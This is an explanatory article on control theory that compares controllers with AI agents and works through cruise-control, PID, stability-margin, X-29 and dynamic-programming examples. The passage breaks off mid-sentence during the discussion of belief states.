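# Controllers as agents: how classical, stochastic and hybrid control theory handle machines that act in the physical world

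## Controllers, plants and kinds of environment

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to make a physical system behave as its designer wants, usually by measuring what the system does and adjusting its inputs. People built control devices long before they had a mathematical theory of them. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, describes an egg incubator that Cornelis Drebbel designed around 1620, in which expanding alcohol lowered a damper on the flue when the box grew too warm. James Watt adapted a spinning governor to the steam engine around 1788, and James Clerk Maxwell published the first systematic study of the stability of such mechanisms in 1868. Thermostats, autopilots, drones and oil refineries now use the same principle of measurement and adjustment.

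All of these contain a part that turns measurements into actions. Control engineers call that part the controller and use "plant" for whatever it acts on, even a car or a room. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the terms "agent" and "environment", which correspond closely but not exactly to controller and plant.

### A car that holds its speed

Suppose a car has to hold 65 miles per hour (mph). Franklin and colleagues work this example with round numbers, leaving out at first the time that the car takes to respond. Near 65 mph, each extra degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill grade takes off 5 mph. Write u for the throttle angle in degrees, w for the grade in per cent and y for the speed at which the car settles. Then

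y = 10u − 5w

One design sets the throttle angle, in degrees, to a tenth of the desired speed, so a desired speed of 65 gives 6.5 degrees. The car does exactly 65 on a level road, but 60 on a 1% climb and 55 on a 2% climb. The design doesn't correct these errors because it doesn't use the speedometer reading to adjust the throttle.

The other design feeds the reading back. It subtracts the measured speed y from the desired speed r and opens the throttle ten degrees for every mph of shortfall, so u = 10(r − y). Substituting this into the equation for the car gives y = (100r − 5w)/101. With r = 65, the car does 64.36 mph on the level and 64.31 mph on the 1% climb. The climb therefore slows the car by about 0.05 mph, compared with 5 mph under the first design. A small shortfall remains even on the level, because the throttle opens only when there is a shortfall. The driver can cancel it by setting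 r to 65.65, or the designer can add integral action, which keeps opening the throttle as long as a shortfall remains.

Feedback also reduces the effect of errors in the designer's model of the car. If a trailer cuts the effect of the throttle from 10 to 9 mph per degree, the fixed-throttle design gives 58.5 mph on a level road, while the feedback design, with r at 65.65, gives 64.93. But with feedback the designer relies on the speedometer instead of the model. If the speedometer reads 5% too high, the feedback car without the trailer settles at about 61.9 mph, while the fixed-throttle car still does 65.

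### State, measurement, disturbance, policy and cost

Cars take time to change speed, and most plants have more going on inside them than one number can describe. Control engineers therefore write a plant in a more general form:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

y(k) = g(x(k), v(k))

Here k counts time steps. The state x(k) is the set of variables that, together with future inputs, determines how the plant will evolve. The control input u(k) is what the controller applies, and the disturbance w(k) is any influence on the plant that the controller does not choose, such as a hill. The function f gives the next state. The measurement y(k) is what the sensors report, v(k) is the sensor noise, and the function g gives the measurement from the state and the noise.

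For the car, the state can be the speed alone. A simple choice of f is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 5u(k) − 2.5w(k), which moves the speed halfway at each step towards the value that throttle and hill would eventually produce. If the throttle stays at 6.5 degrees and the car meets a 1% climb at 65 mph, the next three speeds are 62.5, 61.25 and about 60.6, on the way down to 60. Including time in the model also reveals an instability that the earlier calculations could not show. With the feedback rule of ten degrees per mph, any error in this car's speed would change sign and grow 49.5-fold at every step, though a real throttle would hit its stops first. Franklin and colleagues compare this kind of instability to the squeal of a public-address system with its amplifier turned up too far.

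The modeller decides what goes into the state. In *Planning and Control* (1991), Thomas Dean and Michael Wellman consider a tank in which the fluid must stay 3 metres deep. They describe the tank by two numbers, the fluid's height and the angle of the inlet valve, and leave out everything else because the task does not need it.

The controller chooses u(k) by a rule, its policy, and the rule may use only what has arrived so far:

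u(k) = π(y(0), …, y(k), u(0), …, u(k−1))

MIT's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 7* combines the measurements and past inputs into a single "information vector" and defines a policy as a function of it. The course slides *Dynamic Programming Lecture #11* point out that a policy based on the state x(k) itself, though simpler, cannot be implemented when x(k) is never available.

To compare policies, the designer needs a cost function, which gives each policy a number to keep low. For the car, it could be the squared gap between actual and desired speed, added up over the steps. For the three steps of the climb above, the cost is 6.25 + 14.06 + 19.14, or about 39.5. When disturbances are random, the designer minimises the expected cost, which is the average over all possible disturbances.

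In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the third edition of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig define an agent using terms that correspond almost one for one to those of control theory.

| Control theory | In the car | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Cruise-control unit | Agent |
| Plant, with its disturbances | Car, road and wind | Environment |
| Measurement, y(k) | Speedometer reading | Percept |
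| Control input, u(k) | Throttle angle | Action |
| Policy, π | Rule from readings to throttle | Agent function |
| Cost function | Squared speed error, summed | Performance measure, with the sign reversed |

Their agent function maps every possible sequence of percepts to an action. It does not take past actions as input, but a controller that does not randomise doesn't need them, because it could recompute them from the past measurements. They distinguish the function from the agent program, which is the code that implements it. Even for a simple cruise control, the function would be an endless table with one row for each history of readings, while the program is the single line u = 10(r − y).

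Russell and Norvig also require the performance measure to score the states of the environment, not the agent's opinion of how well it has done. Control theory likewise makes the cost depend on the true state x, not the reading y. Franklin and colleagues retell a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. The supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap while the batch overheated.

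### Acting with and without measurements

The fixed throttle is an example of open-loop control, in which the controller acts without measuring the output it controls. The design that feeds back the speedometer reading is closed-loop, or feedback, control. Open-loop control is often sensible. Dorf's *Introduction to Control Systems* (2004) gives the kitchen toaster as the common example and contrasts it with a driver who steers by watching the road. Dean and Wellman similarly note that ovens are predictable enough that nobody puts a temperature probe in leftovers, whereas the air traffic over a large city needs constant watching. Sensors and computation cost money, so designers have to decide whether to measure or predict.

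Russell and Norvig write in the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that if the environment is fully observable, deterministic and known, the solution to any problem is a fixed sequence of actions, so measurements become unnecessary. A driver with a correct map of Romania can plan the route from Arad to Bucharest beforehand and needs no further observations to choose the roads. If the map may be wrong, or the outcome of an action may vary, the closed loop is safer.

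When the condition fails, open-loop errors tend to accumulate. Poole and Mackworth, in *Designing Agents*, describe a robot that tracks its position by dead reckoning, predicting each new position from the last one and the commands since. If its wheels are 1% larger than the model allows, the estimate is 10 metres out after a kilometre and 100 metres out after ten. Insects can fail in much the same way. Russell and Norvig report that a dung beetle that loses its ball on the way to the nest still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance with it.

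The two approaches combine well. Feedback alone responds to an error only after it appears, which Franklin and colleagues compare to driving in fog so thick that only the nearest bit of road is visible. When a disturbance is predictable, a designer can add feedforward, an early correction based on the forecast. For example, power stations raise steam before the daily peak in demand and use feedback to correct for whatever the forecast missed.

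### Whether a controller is the whole agent

In the historical notes to their chapter on agents, Russell and Norvig write that the concept of a controller is "identical to that of an agent in AI". They add that careful attention to the properties of the environment, and to how they affect agent design, is "most apparent in the control theory tradition". Both statements are worded identically in the third and fourth editions.

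Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agents and Environments*, instead divide an agent into a controller and a body. The body's sensors turn stimuli into percepts for the controller, and its actuators turn the controller's commands into actions. An action may not match its command exactly. For example, a robot commanded to travel east at 1 metre per second may go only roughly east, at a speed that varies. The body can also act without the controller, as when someone presses a robot's stop button.

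Russell and Norvig's chapter is closer to this than their notes suggest. It gives the formula agent = architecture + program, where the architecture is the computing device with its sensors and actuators. In a cruise-control system, the control unit is the program and the computer that runs it, and the agent also includes the speedometer and the motor that moves the throttle. Control engineers count that motor as part of the plant, which Franklin and colleagues define as the process and the actuator together.

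The equations are the same wherever we draw the boundary between agent and environment, but the interpretation of a fault changes. If the throttle motor sticks, the agent as Poole and Mackworth define it has a defect in its body. For the control engineer, the plant has changed, and a good controller ought to tolerate that. Dean and Wellman explain that engineers find their own boundary natural because the controller is the part they design and build. They also warn that the controller is a physical process in the same space and time as the plant. It is therefore a little too strong to call a controller and an agent "identical". A controller corresponds to the deciding part of an agent, which is the part of interest for most purposes in AI. Russell and Norvig call the word "agent" a tool for analysing systems and allow that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent, to no great benefit,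 so applying the word to a thermostat leaves open whether the thermostat has goals.

### Russell and Norvig's three branches

Russell and Norvig support their remark about environments by matching three branches of control theory to three kinds of environment. An environment is fully observable if the sensors give access to everything relevant to the choice of action. It is deterministic if the current state and the action determine the next state, and stochastic if the next state is uncertain and the designer can attach probabilities to the outcomes. The first two columns of the table give their division, and the other two express it in the general form and apply it to the car.

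| Branch | Environment | In the general form | A version of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical control | Fully observable, deterministic | y(k) = x(k); no w or v | Level road, exact speedometer |
| Stochastic optimal control | Partially observable, stochastic | w and v random, with known probabilities | Gusty wind, noisy speedometer |
| Hybrid control | Both discrete and continuous elements | Part of x takes only separate values | Speed varies smoothly, gears change in jumps |

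This table is a useful starting point, and it gets the main emphasis of stochastic optimal control about right. The row for classical control is the least accurate. A cruise control measures only speed. The grade of the road is relevant to the choice of throttle, since a controller that received it could add half a degree of throttle for each per cent of climb, but no sensor measures it. The environment is therefore only partially observable by Russell and Norvig's own definition. Watt's governor likewise measured the engine's speed but not its load.

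"Deterministic" is also a poor description of the environment in classical control. Franklin and colleagues say a control system must be stable, follow its command, resist disturbances, and keep doing all this when the model is somewhat wrong. The last two goals would be pointless in a deterministic environment with a correct model, because the designer could then dispense with feedback altogether, as Russell and Norvig argue in their example of the drive to Bucharest. In classical control, the deterministic part is usually the model on paper. The equation y = 10u − 5w contains no probabilities, but it includes w to account for hills that the controller doesn't know about in advance. Russell and Norvig's term "nondeterministic" fits better, since it describes an environment where actions have several possible outcomes with no probabilities attached. They even classify a refinery controller's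 environment as partially observable and stochastic, although classical feedback is standard in refineries.

For classical control, Russell and Norvig cite a textbook by Dorf and Bishop and another by Kirk. Kirk's is about deterministic optimal control, which looks for the inputs that minimise a cost function when the model has no randomness in it. In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, Sutton, Barto and Williams divide control problems into regulation and tracking, where the output has to follow a reference, and optimal control, where the aim is to maximise or minimise some measure of the plant's behaviour. The cruise control, which holds a speed against hills, belongs to the first group, and Kirk's book covers the second. It looks as though Russell and Norvig filed Kirk under classical because the environments are deterministic, which fits their scheme but not how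 control engineers use the word.

The other two rows have smaller faults. Stochastic optimal control does not require partial observability. The standard problem in *Dynamic Programming Lecture #11* has random disturbances and a policy that reads the state directly, and noisy measurements come later as a complication. Hybrid control can overlap with classical and stochastic control, because a plant that switches between modes, as a car does between gears, can be deterministic or random, and its sensors may or may not reveal the whole state. Even the household thermostat, the first example in Franklin and colleagues' introduction to feedback, combines a furnace that is either on or off with a temperature that varies smoothly. Poole and Mackworth apply the word "hybrid" to a controller that reasons with both discrete and continuous quantities, not to the environment.

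Two kinds of difficulty have no row in the table, though both appear in Russell and Norvig's list of how environments differ. One is an environment whose laws the designer does not know, so that f in the general form is unknown. This is separate from partial observability. A player of a new video game may see the whole screen without knowing what the buttons do. Control theorists have worked on this problem for decades. Sutton and colleagues describe adaptive methods for regulation and tracking, which adjust the controller while it runs, as already well known.

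The other is the presence of other agents. A cruise control can treat the car in front as part of w, like wind, and little goes wrong on an empty motorway. Russell and Norvig suggest treating something as an agent if its behaviour is best described as maximising a performance measure whose value depends on what the first agent does. Other drivers often meet this test. They brake when someone closes up behind them and pull out when someone leaves a gap, so this part of w depends on earlier values of u, and a designer who models it as independent of u will predict it wrongly.

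## Classical feedback control

Classical control grew up around plants with one measurement and one control input, such as a car with a speedometer and a throttle. Suppose the car has a mass of 1000 kg, meets 50 newtons (N) of drag for each metre per second (m/s) of speed, and should travel at 20 m/s. With v for the speed, F for the engine's force and d for the backward pull of a hill, Newton's second law gives

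1000v' = F − 50v − d

where v' is the rate at which the speed changes. Holding 20 m/s on a level road takes 1000 N. An engine fixed at that force would manage it, but on a hill that pulls back with 500 N the car would slow to 10 m/s.

The standard classical controller works from the error e, the target minus the measurement, and adds up three terms:

u = kp·e + ki·∫e dt + kd·e'

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller combines three terms: one proportional to the present error, one to the error accumulated so far, and one to the rate at which the error is changing. According to Hägglund and Guzmán, in *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world*, Nicolas Minorsky first combined the three in 1922, for automatic steering of US Navy ships. The designer chooses the constant, or gain, that multiplies each term.

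### Proportional and integral action

Start with the proportional term alone and a gain of 450, so that F = 450(20 − v). The car settles where this force equals drag plus hill:

450(20 − v) = 50v + d

That gives 18 m/s on level road and 17 m/s on the 500 N hill. The hill now slows the car by 1 m/s, compared with 10 m/s when the engine force was fixed. The car also recovers faster, with a deviation shrinking to about 37% of its size in 2 seconds instead of the 20 it takes without feedback. This is because the gain adds to the drag, so the time constant is 1000/(50 + 450) = 2 seconds.

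A shortfall remains, as it did with the earlier cruise control, and a higher gain reduces but does not eliminate it. With a gain of 4950 the car reaches 19.8 m/s, but from a standstill the controller would command 99,000 N, about ten times the car's weight. High gains also make many plants oscillate. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) simulate a plant made of three identical lags in series. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33% and 17%, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable.

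The integral term removes the shortfall because the force can then settle only when the error is zero. Åström and Murray argue that if the control input and the error both settle to constant values, the integral must have settled too, which is possible only if the constant error is zero. This argument applies to nonlinear plants and doesn't require a correct model of the plant, but the designer has to establish separately that the loop settles.

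For the car, differentiating the equation of motion once, with a constant hill, gives

1000v'' + (50 + 450)v' + ki(v − 20) = 0

Its solutions are built from terms of the form e^(st), where s is a root of 1000s² + 500s + ki = 0. Engineers call these roots the poles of the closed loop. The speed returns to target without oscillating if the roots are real, which requires 500² to be at least 4 × 1000 × ki. At ki = 62.5, both roots equal −0.25. This is critical damping, the fastest return without oscillation at this proportional gain. With ki = 40, the roots are −0.1 and −0.4, and the slower term decays with a time constant of 10 seconds. With ki = 312.5, the speed oscillates around the target with a period of about 12.6 seconds.

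With the critical value, the 500 N hill slows the car to 19.26 m/s after four seconds, and the speed then climbs back to 20 m/s. By then the integral term has risen by 500 N and equals the force needed to overcome drag and the hill together, although no sensor measures the hill. The accumulated speed error is the distance the car has fallen behind, which is 500/62.5, or 8 metres. Doubling the integral gain would halve that distance but cause some oscillation.

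A critically damped controller can still overshoot. If the driver raises the target from 15 to 20 m/s, the car passes 20 after five seconds and peaks at about 20.4, because by the time the error reaches zero the integral term has accumulated more than is needed to hold 20 m/s. A common remedy, which Åström and Murray also describe, is to apply the proportional term only to the measured speed, so that a new target enters only through the integral. This removes the overshoot, but the car takes longer to reach its new speed.

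*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) applies the same three terms to a language model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Proportional steering also leaves an offset, and the paper uses the integral term to remove it.

### Derivative action

A derivative term would do little for the cruise control. Since the target is constant, the term equals −kd·v', which affects the car's response as extra mass would. The term becomes useful when the controlled quantity has momentum, as position does.

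Suppose the controller has to bring the same car to rest at a mark on the road, using engine and brakes, and let x be the distance from the mark. With F = −250x, the car behaves like a weight on a spring. It overshoots the mark and comes back with a period of about 12.6 seconds, and each swing is only 27% smaller than the one before. Adding a derivative term with a gain of 950 gives

1000x'' + (50 + 950)x' + 250x = 0

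which has two equal roots at −0.5, so the car stops at the mark without swinging. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the same kind of plant, a mass that a force pushes about, to show how the two gains trade speed against overshoot.

We can also read the derivative term as a forecast. The sum 250x + 950x' equals 250(x + 3.8x'), which is the proportional response to the position the car would reach in 3.8 seconds at its current speed. The forecast depends on an accurate estimate of x'. If two position readings taken 0.1 seconds apart are wrong by 1 cm in opposite directions, the estimated speed is off by 0.2 m/s and the derivative term by 190 N, while a 1 cm error changes the proportional term by only 2.5 N.

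For this reason many engineers leave the derivative term out. Åström and Hägglund (2019) write that most PID controllers run as PI controllers. Åström and Murray cite a survey of over 100 boiler-turbine units in China's Guangdong province, in which 94.4% of the controllers were PI, 3.7% were full PID and 1.9% were more advanced.

### Delay

The sensor, the computer and the engine all take time, so suppose the force now responds to the speed T seconds ago instead of responding instantly. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability* explains that in a high-gain loop the controller then over-corrects, and if the over-correction is larger than the original error, the errors grow until the hardware limits them.

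To find the limit for the car, ignore drag and write x for the deviation from the settled speed. With proportional control,

x'(t) = −k·x(t − T)

where k = 450/1000 = 0.45 per second. On the edge of instability, x oscillates for ever without growing or shrinking. Try x = cos(ωt). The left side is −ω·sin(ωt) and the right side is −k·cos(ωt − ωT). They agree at all times if ω = k and the delay amounts to a quarter of a cycle, ωT = π/2, because a cosine that is a quarter-cycle late is a sine. Hence the loop is stable only if

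kT < π/2

and for this car T must stay below 1.571/0.45, or about 3.5 seconds. At the limit the speed oscillates with a period of 14 seconds, and the engine pushes hardest just as the car passes its target speed on the way up. Oscillation starts well before instability: above a delay of about 0.8 seconds the car already overshoots.

Including the drag raises the limit slightly, to 3.8 seconds. Including the integral term, with its gain of 62.5, lowers it to about 3.0 seconds, because accumulated error is old information and acts rather like extra delay. The inequality also implies that a designer who doubles the gain to halve the offset must halve the delay to keep the same distance from instability.

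In 1942, John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols introduced a tuning method based on the point at which a loop starts to oscillate. The engineer switches off the integral and derivative terms and raises the proportional gain until the loop just oscillates. For a PI controller, the rule sets the proportional gain to 45% of that critical value and derives the integral gain from the period of the oscillation. The method became popular because it requires no model. Åström and Murray consider the resulting loops too fragile, and a later rule in their book sets the proportional gain to 16% of the critical value. Many commercial controllers run a mild version of this experiment automatically at the press of a button.

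### Frequency response and stability margins

The calculation with cos(ωt) also works for more complicated loops. If the plant and controller are linear and stable, we can cut the loop where the controller receives the error, feed in a sine wave of frequency ω, and get back a sine wave of the same frequency, scaled and delayed. The magnitude of the complex number L(iω) gives the scaling, and its angle gives the lag. The values of L(iω) over all frequencies make up the loop's frequency response.

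L = −1 means that a wave returns at its original size and half a cycle late. The controller subtracts the measurement from the target, so the returning wave exactly replaces the one the engineer fed in, and the oscillation sustains itself if the loop is closed. For the car without drag, the length of L is 0.45/ω and the lag is 90° plus ωT from the delay. At ω = 0.45 the length is 1, and the lag reaches 180° when T is 3.5 seconds, as before.

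Harry Nyquist's criterion extends this to a full test of stability. It uses a plot of L(iω) in the complex plane as ω runs from minus to plus infinity. FBSwiki's *Frequency Domain Analysis* states that a loop that is stable when open is also stable when closed if the curve makes no net encirclement of the point −1. In general, the number of unstable poles of the closed loop is the number in the open loop plus the number of clockwise encirclements. With an unstable plant, the closed loop is therefore stable only if the curve circles −1 anticlockwise once for each unstable pole, and the loop can be unstable if the gain is too low as well as too high.

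An engineer can judge the stability of an electronic amplifier from a measured response curve, without any model of the circuit (Lund University, 2018). This is useful because control engineers have to work with plants that have no exact model.

The designer can then use the distance between the curve and −1 to judge how wrong the model can be before the loop becomes unstable. The usual measures below are calculated for the car with a one-second delay and no drag.

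| Measure | Meaning | Value for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Gain margin | Factor by which the loop's gain can grow before instability | 3.5 |
| Phase margin | Extra lag the loop can take at the frequency where L has length 1 | 64° |
| Delay margin | Extra delay the loop can take | 2.5 s |
| Stability margin | Shortest distance from the curve to −1 | 0.66 |

With this gain margin, the loop would still be stable if the engine were 3.5 times as strong as the designer believed, or the car 3.5 times lighter. The car meets both of the typical flight control requirements given in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025), which are a gain margin of 6 decibels (a factor of two) and a phase margin of 45°.

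Each of the first three measures accounts for only one kind of error at a time. A loop may remain stable with a doubled gain or with 45° of extra lag, yet become unstable when small errors in gain and lag occur together. The stability margin covers such combinations, and Grauer prefers it for that reason. All of these measures apply to a linear model near one operating condition, so a designer who wants margins over the whole range of speeds and loads has to compute them at many points.

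### Bode's integral

The stability margin also measures how much feedback can make things worse. A closed loop multiplies the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω by the length of

S(iω) = 1/(1 + L(iω))

compared with the same plant without feedback. This is the sensitivity function. For the car with its one-second delay, a slow disturbance with a period of about a minute, such as rolling hills, has only 22% of its former effect. For gusts that come every 5.7 seconds, the factor is 1.5, so the cruise control makes the car's speed vary more than a fixed throttle would. The peak of 1.5 is one divided by the stability margin of 0.66.

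Hendrik Bode showed in the 1940s that no cleverer design avoids this. For a loop that is stable when open,

∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = 0, with ω from 0 to infinity

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the curve down at some frequencies raises it at others. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) states that L must have at least two more poles than zeros for this result to hold, which means roughly that L falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. The car with proportional control and no delay doesn't meet this condition, and in this model feedback reduces disturbances at every frequency. But the throttle and the engine each add a lag, so a real car does meet it.

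If the open loop has unstable poles p, the right-hand side is no longer zero:

∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles)

The amplification must now outweigh the reduction, and the excess grows with the speed at which the plant diverges when left alone.

### Stein and the X-29

Gunter Stein, who worked on flight control at Honeywell, built his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable* around these integrals. In the printed version, Stein (2003) treats them as conservation laws and calls the conserved quantity "dirt". A designer can remove dirt at one frequency only by adding it at another, and an unstable plant starts with more of it than a stable one.

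Stein argues that the dirt cannot be spread thinly over an infinite range of frequencies, because the loop would have to follow its design precisely at very high frequencies, where no hardware behaves predictably. Each system has an "available bandwidth", a frequency above which the designer can guarantee only that the response dies away, and all the dirt has to fit below it. Balancing a broomstick shows the effect. The stick's unstable pole is the square root of gravity divided by length, so shorter sticks fall faster, while human reactions limit the available bandwidth to about 2 cycles per second. Stein calculates that the necessary amplification rises steeply for sticks under a foot and a half.

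Stein's main case is the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speed to reduce drag, which made it highly unstable at subsonic speed. The unstable pole reached 6 radians per second (rad/s), so a small pitching error would double every 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick. He puts the available bandwidth at 40 rad/s and wants good performance up to about 3 rad/s.

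Suppose the sensitivity rises in proportion to frequency up to 3 rad/s, stays flat at its peak M up to 40, and equals 1 beyond that. Bode's integral then becomes 40·ln M − 3 = 6π, which gives

M = exp((6π + 3)/40) ≈ 1.73

Stein reads an M of about 1.75 from his chart. Stability alone accounts for most of this, since M would still be 1.6 if the designers had dropped the 3 and asked for no performance. The best phase margin Stein could get from a realisable loop of this shape was 35°, but the military specification required 45°. By the same formula, guaranteeing 45° would have taken an available bandwidth of about 82 rad/s.

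Several design teams had argued for years over why none could meet the specification. Stein believed the automated design tools they used had hidden the limit from them. The aircraft flew because the authorities relaxed the requirement, and it completed 374 test flights without incident.

Grauer, an engineer at NASA, checked the integral against detailed models of the X-29 and found it exactly right. In one flight condition with an unstable pole of 3.0517 rad/s, he computed it for three versions of the loop, and each time it came to 9.5872, which is 3.0517π. He also confirmed Stein's figure of 40 rad/s for the available bandwidth, but explained it differently. Stein had attributed the limit to the bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the computer. Grauer attributes it to the actuators that move the control surfaces, together with a part of the control law that compensates for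 their lag. Without that part, the available bandwidth would have been about 25 rad/s. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein had called it a constraint that the hardware fixes in advance.

This weakens the back-of-the-envelope calculation as a design tool. In one of Grauer's models, with a pole at 5.1 rad/s, the peak sensitivity was 2.7, well above Stein's estimate for a more unstable pole. When he applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft about half as unstable, plausible guesses for the bandwidth gave answers that were too optimistic. He concludes that the method gives insight but is too imprecise to set design limits. His criticism doesn't affect the conservation law, because the error comes from guessing the available bandwidth.

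### Saturation and integral windup

All the results on frequency response assume that the plant delivers whatever the controller commands. But real actuators saturate, so a throttle can't open past its limit, and a control surface is limited in both how far and how fast it can move.

Actuator saturation can cause a loss of control when the plant is unstable. Take x' = 6x + u, where the controller can supply at most 3 units of u in either direction. Once x exceeds 0.5, the term 6x is larger than 3, and x grows whatever the controller does. A loop around an unstable plant with limited inputs is therefore stable only locally, however good its margins. The prototype of the Saab Gripen, a fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in 1989, and Stein's later notes attribute the crash to oscillations that involved actuator saturation. Another Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar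 reasons. Stein also applies the argument to the Chernobyl reactor, but warns that the simplified interpretation is his own. At low power, the reactor's reaction strengthened as more water turned to steam. In the last seconds, the power controller drove in all the control rods available to it, but even at full speed they moved too slowly. The instability was mild, comparable to that of a ten-foot broomstick, but the operators had left the controller with too little control authority to counter it.

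In a stable plant, saturation causes problems mainly through the integral term. Suppose the car's engine can give at most 1400 N. The car's top speed on the 500 N hill is then 18 m/s, where drag takes the remaining 900 N. At that speed the proportional term contributes 900 N, so an integral term of 500 N is enough to open the throttle fully. But the error is still 2 m/s, so the integral term keeps growing by 62.5 × 2 = 125 N every second. After a minute it has reached 8000 N, of which the engine can deliver only 500 N.

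Then the road levels out. The car passes 20 m/s after 4.5 seconds and keeps accelerating, because the commanded force is still far above 1400 N. The throttle stays fully open for about 27 seconds after the crest, and by then the car is going 25.4 m/s. Engineers call this integral windup. While it lasts, changes in the measured speed no longer change the force, so the loop is effectively open.

The standard fix, anti-windup, compares the commanded input with what the actuator can deliver and feeds the difference back to the integrator. If anti-windup holds the integral term at 500 N on the hill, the car's speed after the crest is 20 − 2e^(−t/4), which rises toward 20 without overshoot.

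The one-line formula thus needs a fair amount of code around it. Sundström, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to PID Controller Implementation*, say the basic form will not work in practical applications, mainly because of actuator limits. *Beyond the Control Equations* (2026), a study of robot control software, concludes that programmers appear to implement critical elements of their controllers ad hoc. The PID and other model-free controllers it analysed had no explicit method for turning the continuous formula into time steps. Bauer, Sundström and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Standardising PID Controllers in the Process Industry*, count 52 possible inputs and 29 outputs on one commercial PID block from ABB, a large supplier, and complain that vendors keep the code hidden.

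### Missing abilities and continued use

As an agent, a PID controller has limited foresight, because only its derivative term predicts, by extending the current trend in a straight line. A PI controller lacks that term and makes no prediction. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, recall a remark from a 1989 conference that using a PI controller is like driving by the rear-view mirror, and that model predictive control would soon replace PI control. A model predictive controller uses a model of the plant to plan a sequence of inputs, applies the first, and plans again after the next measurement.

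The PID controller also has no explicit objective. The designer weighed such things as fuel, comfort and punctuality beforehand, but nobody can tell from the gains 450 and 62.5 which mattered most. Anyone who wants to change the balance must retune the gains and test the result. The formula also cannot express a hard limit on the state. If the legal maximum were 20.2 m/s, the speed would have exceeded it when it peaked at 20.4 m/s after a change of target, and no term in the controller refers to the limit. Engineers have to add such limits from outside, for example by restricting the target or switching to another controller.

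The 1989 forecast was nevertheless wrong. A 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, which Åström and Murray quote, found that 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. Hägglund and Guzmán, writing in 2024, put its share at more than 90% of industrial control solutions. In *Toward Standardising PID Controllers in the Process Industry*, Bauer (2026) told a workshop in August 2026 that "Process control runs on PID". These writers all specialise in PID control, and the 2024 figure doesn't come with a new count, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but there is little doubt that PID dominates.

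Part of the explanation is that replacing PID with a more complex controller often gains little in a single loop. Hägglund and Guzmán cite a comparison on 124 stable processes between PID and linear controllers of any complexity, with the same robustness requirements. Replacing PID never reduced the accumulated error after a disturbance by more than 50%. They call PID close to optimal, which seems generous, since halving the error would be useful in some plants. Their argument about maintenance is more convincing. When a sensor needs replacing, the plant's own operators can switch one PID loop to manual, fit the new sensor, retune and switch back while the rest of the plant keeps running. With a model predictive controller, someone has to update the model, which often means hiring a consultant. In *Lessons Learned during 50 Years in Control*, Hägglund (2026) recalls that he and his fellow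 researchers were wrong to keep proposing something advanced to an instrument maker whose staff wanted something simple.

More advanced methods have mostly been added on top of PID control. In a large plant, a model predictive controller may calculate the best temperatures and flows every few minutes and send them as targets to hundreds of PID loops, which handle the fast disturbances. Robots have a similar arrangement. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, considers PID best suited to tasks with few variables and nearly constant dynamics. It notes that PID is often still used at the actuators because engineers know how it fails and can inspect what it does.

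## Stochastic optimal control

Unlike PID design, stochastic optimal control begins with an explicit objective. The designer writes down a cost function, a model of the plant, and probabilities for the disturbances and sensor errors, then looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost. Richard Bellman developed the main method, dynamic programming, in the 1950s.

### Bellman's recursion

Suppose a factory pump is either healthy or faulty. Each morning a controller either runs the pump as it is or replaces it first, which costs 15. A faulty pump costs 10 a day in lost production. A healthy one costs nothing to run but turns faulty overnight with probability 0.2. For now, the controller can observe the pump's state.

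Dynamic programming works backward from the last day. On that day, running a faulty pump costs 10 and replacing it costs 15, so the controller should run it. With two days left, running it on both days costs 20, while replacing it costs 15 plus a 0.2 chance of a further 10 tomorrow, an expected total of 17, so the controller should replace it. A healthy pump with two days left has an expected cost of 2. With three days left, a healthy pump has an expected cost of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 17 = 5, and a faulty one has an expected cost of 15 + 5 = 20.

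These numbers are values of the cost-to-go J, the lowest expected cost from a given state and time to the end. If c(x, u) is the cost of one step, Bellman's recursion is

J(k, x) = min over u of E[c(x, u) + J(k+1, f(x, u, w))]

The recursion works because the state contains everything about the past that affects the future, so the best decisions from a given state don't depend on how the plant reached it. This requires disturbances that are independent from one step to the next. If faults were more common in hot weeks, the weather would have to be part of the state. The recursion also avoids comparing every possible sequence of decisions, of which there are more than a billion over 30 days. It needs only 120 small calculations, one for each combination of day, state and action.

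The last-day result is typical of problems with a deadline. Kappen's *An introduction to stochastic control theory, path integrals and reinforcement learning* gives the example of a person who is fairly happy with their job, for whom looking for a better one is worth the upheaval only if they have a long life ahead.

### Belief states

Now suppose the controller cannot observe the pump's condition directly. It has only a vibration alarm, which sounds on 90% of mornings when the pump is faulty and on 10% when it is healthy. Let b be the probability that the pump is faulty, given the history so far. If b is 0.2 and the alarm sounds, Bayes' rule raises b to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. If the alarm stays silent, b falls to about 0.03. Running the pump for a day then raises b to b + 0.2(1 − b), because a healthy pump has a 20% chance of failing overnight.

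The probability b is the belief state of this problem. In general, the belief state is a probability distribution over all possible states, and Bellman's recursion carries over with b in place of x:

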